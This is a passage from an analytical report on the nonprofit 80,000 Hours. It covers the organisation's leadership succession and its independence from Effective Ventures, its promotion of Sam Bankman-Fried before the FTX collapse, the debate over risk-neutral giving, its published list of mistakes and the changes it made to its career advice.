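It is hard to say how much of the shortfall came from the lack of a permanent leader. 80,000 Hours had warned in the two-year review that its fundraising would depend heavily on how much money was available, and FTX's failure had just removed a large source of funding for effective altruism. In the 2025 review, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the long period of interim arrangements had created uncertainty and "made it harder to make ambitious, long-term plans", but it did not link this to particular hires or budgets. This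 is still plausible, because an interim chief has good reason to leave large commitments to whoever comes next, and until October 2023 nobody knew whether that would be Lempel.

### A new chief executive and a separate organisation

In October 2023 Lempel decided not to return to 80,000 Hours when his time at Effective Ventures ended. He was going to work at Open Philanthropy, the organisation's largest funder. 80,000 Hours advertised the post with a deadline of 10 December and said it would more likely than not choose someone from its own staff.

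The new chief executive was Niel Bowerman, a physicist by training who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and later joined 80,000 Hours. Wiblin's *Announcing Niel Bowerman as the next CEO of 80,000 Hours* described how a committee of five, including MacAskill and Wiblin himself, chose him. The committee considered three internal candidates and dozens of outsiders, and scored the leading ones on qualities such as judgement, drive and commitment to the mission, using evidence that included work tests and staff surveys. It also consulted Todd and Lempel. The boards of both Effective Ventures charities approved the choice in January 2024, and Mayer expected to become chief operations officer. Bowerman was the fourth person to lead 80,000 Hours in 20 months.

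By then 80,000 Hours had also decided to leave Effective Ventures, an option it had considered at various points over three years and looked into seriously in May 2023. *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*, published that December, gave one reason as the "financial, legal, and reputational risks" raised by ties to other projects. 80,000 Hours also wanted operations and governance designed for its own needs. Effective Ventures had meanwhile decided to release all its projects and wind itself down. Robinson also thought each project would ideally get more attention and support from its own board, as the existing boards had been concentrating on Effective Ventures as a whole.

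The separation took effect on 1 April 2025. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced two new British bodies. 80,000 Hours Limited, a non-profit company, runs the programmes, and the 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. The company began with five directors and the charity with three trustees. Anna Weldon sat on both boards.

This ended the arrangement under which another project's donor could put 80,000 Hours at legal risk, but the organisation remained close to the same small network. Weldon was chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had served on an Effective Ventures board. Another trustee was Effective Ventures' general counsel, and one of the directors worked at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given 80,000 Hours more than £20m. No other listed donor has given more than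 £2m, so a separate legal structure would be little help if Coefficient Giving ran into trouble.

After becoming independent, 80,000 Hours also had to do work that Effective Ventures used to do, such as finance and human resources. When it reached 50 primary staff in early 2026, 15 of them worked in operations, more than in any other team. Some of its recent growth therefore replaces staff whom Effective Ventures had employed. In a hiring announcement that May, Koehler (2026) still called staff capacity one of the organisation's biggest bottlenecks.

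The chief executive role, at least, has been stable since Bowerman's appointment. 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team* lists him as chief executive, and its half-year update from March 2026 reports no change of leader. The operations team was then preparing for the organisation's first audit as an independent body.

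## Promoting Bankman-Fried, the other recorded mistakes and the changes to the advice

80,000 Hours had praised Bankman-Fried prominently to its readers, though it had received little money from him. After FTX failed, it put this praise first among its recorded mistakes for 2021 and 2022, and in May 2023 it published a list of changes to its advice.

### How 80,000 Hours presented him

80,000 Hours' website carried a reader story, *Sam Bankman-Fried*, which remains online beneath a statement about the collapse. It describes how he met MacAskill in 2013, after MacAskill gave a talk that covered earning to give. Bankman-Fried decided he might do more good by funding several people better qualified than himself than by attempting the work on his own. He joined the trading firm Jane Street, gave away hundreds of thousands of dollars, and later founded Alameda Research and FTX. 80,000 Hours wrote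 that earning to give was letting him have "a pretty staggering impact".

The story disclosed that Bankman-Fried had donated to 80,000 Hours and warned that estimates of his wealth were very volatile. It did not discuss who supervised FTX or what might happen to its customers. It reported that he had given away millions out of an estimated $16.2bn, so most of the good it credited him with had not yet happened.

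Wiblin interviewed Bankman-Fried in February 2022, and 80,000 Hours (2022) released the episode that April. According to the transcript, Wiblin introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, and told listeners where to apply for his foundation's grants. Wiblin also mentioned that Bankman-Fried was a long-time vegan who slept on a beanbag at his office and lived with roommates.

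Nine months before FTX went bankrupt, Wiblin asked Bankman-Fried why anyone should believe that he would give his fortune away. Bankman-Fried said he had given $50m to $100m so far and suggested checking again in a year. Wiblin then said he didn't doubt it himself, because Bankman-Fried would get nothing out of fast cars and yachts. Bankman-Fried admitted only to liking "nice apartments". Asked how likely he was to end up giving less than $1bn, he put the chance below 10 per cent.

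### The $15 billion bet

The episode's blurb described a choice between donating $1bn for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of donating $15bn. The gamble has an expected value of 0.1 × $15bn = $1.5bn. The blurb recommended the gamble and called this approach to philanthropy "totally rational". The calculation is correct for dollars, but it applies to the good done only if each extra billion helps as much as the first.

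Wiblin had made a similar argument in the interview. He said altruists "kind of want to just be risk neutral", and that staking $10bn on an even chance of $20bn or nothing was "not so crazy" from an altruistic point of view. The expected value of that bet is $10bn, the same as the stake, so it is a bad bet if extra money does even slightly less good than the money before it.

After the collapse the journalist Matt Yglesias criticised the blurb, and Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, agreed with him. Wiblin said he would lean towards the certain $1bn over the gamble on $15bn, because a foundation with $15bn would multiply the money going to the neglected problems Bankman-Fried cared about by two to five times and would end up funding more mediocre projects. He would still gamble if the choice were between a certain $1m and a 10 per cent chance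 of $15m, because even $15m spread over several years would add less than 1 per cent to the funding of the fields he favoured.

He left out a formal calculation, partly because he thought people might give a simple model too much weight. But he noted that 80,000 Hours' framework for comparing problems implies logarithmic returns if one of its terms is held constant, meaning that each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good. That is enough to test his conclusion.

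| Money from other donors | Effect of an extra $15bn | Doublings from a certain $1bn | Expected doublings from a 10% chance of $15bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15bn | Twofold increase | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| $3.75bn | Fivefold increase | 0.34 | 0.23 |

On this model the gamble is slightly better at the lower end of Wiblin's range and clearly worse at the upper end. The two options are equal when other donors provide about $11.5bn. The blurb's advice was therefore not absurd, but it depended on an unstated estimate of other funding.

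Misha Yagudin, a forum reader, complained that Wiblin hadn't looked at actual returns. Yagudin thought altruists should probably take the gamble, because refusing it implied that the value of an extra dollar would fall roughly threefold or more. Wiblin replied that there was a plausible case for either choice.

Some of Wiblin's reasons for caution apply whether or not returns diminish. A donor who loses an existing endowment leaves organisations and careers half-built, which can be worse than never having given. Wiblin regretted not asking Bankman-Fried about this danger. Donors also tend to lose money at the same time, for instance in recessions. He also stressed that, if the news reports were accurate, FTX had misused other people's money, not just made a bet and lost. No view about diminishing returns would justify such misuse.

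A commenter called pseudonym asked how Wiblin could have published, for simplicity, an approach he now considered "severely misguided", and what that implied about the rest of the site. Wiblin answered that he had always held the more cautious view, and that by "totally rational" he had meant thinking in expected values, not maximising dollars. He said he had wanted to explain a basic idea to listeners, almost none of whom would ever control billions.

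He also said that colleagues debated the main articles at length but rarely checked the substance of the posts that accompanied podcast episodes. He had expected the interviews to supply the nuance that short posts lacked, but this interview contained the same oversimplification as the post.

### What 80,000 Hours admitted

On the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, Wiblin wrote in *My reaction to FTX* (2022) that making risky trades with depositors' money without telling them was "grossly immoral". The official statement, *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (80,000 Hours, 2022), followed six days later, on 17 November, when staff needed central approval for anything they said about FTX. It was more guarded, condemning any immoral or illegal actions but saying that the organisation did not know for sure whether anything illegal had happened.

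80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had celebrated Bankman-Fried's apparent success and written about encouraging him to earn to give. It began removing passages that praised him, but kept some for transparency. On 30 November it also removed links to the Future Fund, which it had recommended as a place to work or apply for money.

In the summary of the two-year review, 80,000 Hours said it regretted holding Bankman-Fried up as a positive example and felt "humbled". On its mistakes page, it also wrote that it should not have featured him prominently, had updated its vetting of such stories, and regretted parts of its handling of the podcast. It did not explain what vetting the original story had received or what the new procedure involved.

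In an appendix to *My updates after FTX* (2023), Todd called it a mistake to have affiliated 80,000 Hours so closely with Bankman-Fried and "not to investigate it more". He had also stopped assuming that people in effective altruism were more trustworthy than average.

In the discussion below his post, Todd put more weight on personality than on ideas. He worried most about people who were very confident in utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and had no qualms about acting on it. He said Bankman-Fried was a committed utilitarian before he encountered effective altruism. If so, he did not get that outlook from the movement, but 80,000 Hours did encourage him to pursue great wealth and then publicized his success.

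### What critics said it left unanswered

A commenter called Pagw objected that 80,000 Hours had gone beyond affiliating with Bankman-Fried and had "promoted him with untrue information", especially about his frugality. Wiblin replied that he had believed what he read in the press, that Bankman-Fried had not contradicted it, and that as far as he could remember nobody had contacted him afterwards to correct it. He apologised for any false impression. Pagw accepted this, but still thought Todd should have listed the misinformation as a separate mistake.

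Other commenters said that some 80,000 Hours staff had been among the early Alameda employees who left in 2018 thinking badly of Bankman-Fried, and asked whether the organisation's leaders had heard the warnings. One added that even leaders who had heard them could not have been expected to foresee fraud on such a scale. Someone at 80,000 Hours replied that the team was still discussing the matter and hoped to say more later. The person who replied also wished they had done more to investigate what happened at Alameda.

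Neither the mistakes page nor the list of changes from May 2023 records whether anyone in charge had heard the warnings. Better vetting is a sensible response if nobody had, but if they had, the failure was in how they weighed what they knew, and a new vetting procedure might not fix that.

Others besides 80,000 Hours were silent too. MacAskill, in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), wrote that he had drafted a post soon after the collapse and still felt "pretty clueless" about what he and Effective Ventures should have said, and when.

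### The changes to the advice

Todd, Koehler and their colleague Cody Fenwick revised the website. In the May 2023 list, 80,000 Hours said it now used Bankman-Fried as a negative example in its advice on earning to give. It discussed the risks of harm and corruption at more length and was more sceptical of highly ambitious versions of the path. It had also begun to vet its case studies more.

Several changes concerned how readers should pursue good ends:

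- People should generally limit the possible downsides, for themselves and for the world, before seeking upsides.
- They should cultivate good character and respect a range of values, and avoid acts that common sense regards as very wrong, even for a supposed greater good.
- Influential people need governance and accountability.

80,000 Hours also toned down its language about maximising, on its website and in its marketing. It began to write about doing "more good" rather than "the most good", or to describe doing good as one important goal among several. The team did not fully agree on the details, but generally thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's "naive maximising" had contributed to the decisions behind the collapse. The change in wording is a reasonable precaution, but it rests on a guess about his motives.

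The organisation slightly reduced its emphasis on getting involved in effective altruism, whose historical impact now looked "murkier". It also removed founding new projects from its list of top-priority careers. The reasons for this were more practical than ethical, as there was less money for new projects after FTX failed and many projects already existed.

80,000 Hours stood by "the vast majority" of its advice. It still thought that many people underrate ambition in doing good, that helping more people is better than helping fewer, and that earning to give can work with the right safeguards. It also still encouraged readers to join effective altruism.

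80,000 Hours had already published much of the relevant advice when it promoted Bankman-Fried, but had not applied it to him. In the notes to Wiblin's separate episode on the collapse, it linked to an older interview about why breaking rules for a good cause is a bad idea, and to articles on harmful jobs and accidental harm. Wiblin dated the article on accidental harm to 2018. Making the warnings more prominent may help readers, but the extra vetting addresses the organisation's own error most directly. 80,000 Hours said it had concentrated on individual conduct because its written advice is about personal career choices, and that it also supported better governance across the movement.

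The new edition of the career guide brought the revised advice to a large audience later in 2023. 80,000 Hours says the guide gives more space to avoiding harm and presents Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale. In the month after the guide's launch, newsletter sign-ups more than tripled from the month before. 80,000 Hours has not published evidence on whether the new warnings changed what readers did.

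### The other recorded mistakes

The mistakes page lists several other errors for 2021 and 2022, though some began earlier.

| Mistake | Scale given | Response reported |
|---|---|---|
| Featuring Bankman-Fried | None | Removed most references and changed vetting |
| Advice on biology research | One call, before 2019 | None |
| Office searches | Hundreds of staff hours over five years | Delayed one move |
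| Underestimated costs | Salaries rose 15%, not the expected 7% | Raised $1.25m in mid-2022 |
| Unclear house views | None | Project for 2023 |
| Faults in the book giveaway | About 3,250 people clicked on wrong instructions; 1,700 got books without subscribing | Emailed correct instructions |
| Fault in the user survey | Many people missed 14 key questions | Apologised and sent a link to the questions |

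The biology case may have been the most serious of these. An adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some research, and the person advised published work to further their career. That person later regretted it, because they thought the work might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours did not name the research, and it had good reason to withhold details that could identify the person or draw attention to the work. It also did not say whether it had changed how it trains advisers, though it could have described any change without those details.

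80,000 Hours wasted time on office searches because it was unsure of its larger plans and had not made clear who was responsible for what. It came close to signing a lease three times but backed out, once because it had decided to move countries, once because refurbishment would take too long, and once because a fuller calculation showed that the extra space was not worth the cost.

The financial error dates from the end of 2020, when 80,000 Hours raised what it thought would leave it with a year's spending in reserve at the end of 2022. It underestimated salaries, office costs and the growth in spending expected for 2023. Separately, the software that estimated its reserves failed in 2021, and staff did not notice for some months.

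Readers could not easily tell the organisation's house views from an individual author's. An earlier entry on the page reports a large misunderstanding of the organisation's position. When Mayer informally polled engaged members of effective altruism in early 2020, they thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times more highly than its staff did.

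The marketing errors were minor by comparison. The 1,700 books cost roughly $39,000, at about $23 each, and 80,000 Hours was not sure that sending them was a bad outcome, since the recipients seemed to want them.

The page is most precise about the least serious mistakes. 80,000 Hours counted clicks on a faulty email but did not say how many people had read the Bankman-Fried story or heard the interview, figures it could presumably have estimated. It also did not explain how the story had passed whatever checks existed. It had been more thorough about a smaller mistake in 2020, when some listeners found an unfinished podcast episode in a private feed. 80,000 Hours explained how this happened, listed three things the staff might have got wrong, and reported that they had apologised to the guest and moved to another hosting company. Legal advice may explain some of the difference.

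### Public self-criticism after 2023

80,000 Hours was still more forthcoming than the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose annual review described 2022 as "a year of continued growth". One forum reader called that misleading and said the review badly understated the FTX disaster. Another was surprised that its section on what had gone badly did not cover FTX. The Centre replied that it was responsible for particular programmes, such as conferences and the forum, and that many of these had grown or improved. It said it was still considering what it should have done differently about FTX, and agreed that the review should have said so at the start.

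80,000 Hours also opened its two-year review with growth figures, but it included its regret over Bankman-Fried in the same one-page summary. It could less easily separate its own performance from the scandal because it had published the endorsement itself. It also had about two more months to decide what to say.

The founder of another organisation valued this openness, commenting under 80,000 Hours' forum summary of the review that the group's public documents had taught them a lot about how to run an organisation.

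80,000 Hours stopped updating its mistakes page in early 2023. In a notice at the top of the page, it says that staff continue to learn from mistakes internally and refers readers to its organisational reviews for its current public thinking. But in the only full review since then, from 2025, it deliberately left out "opinionated reflections" and attributed the positive tone partly to the difficulty of writing clearly about challenges. The review reports some disappointments, including the weak results of paid advertising, but has no section on mistakes. The marketing team's failed recruitment in 2024 became public only through a forum comment.
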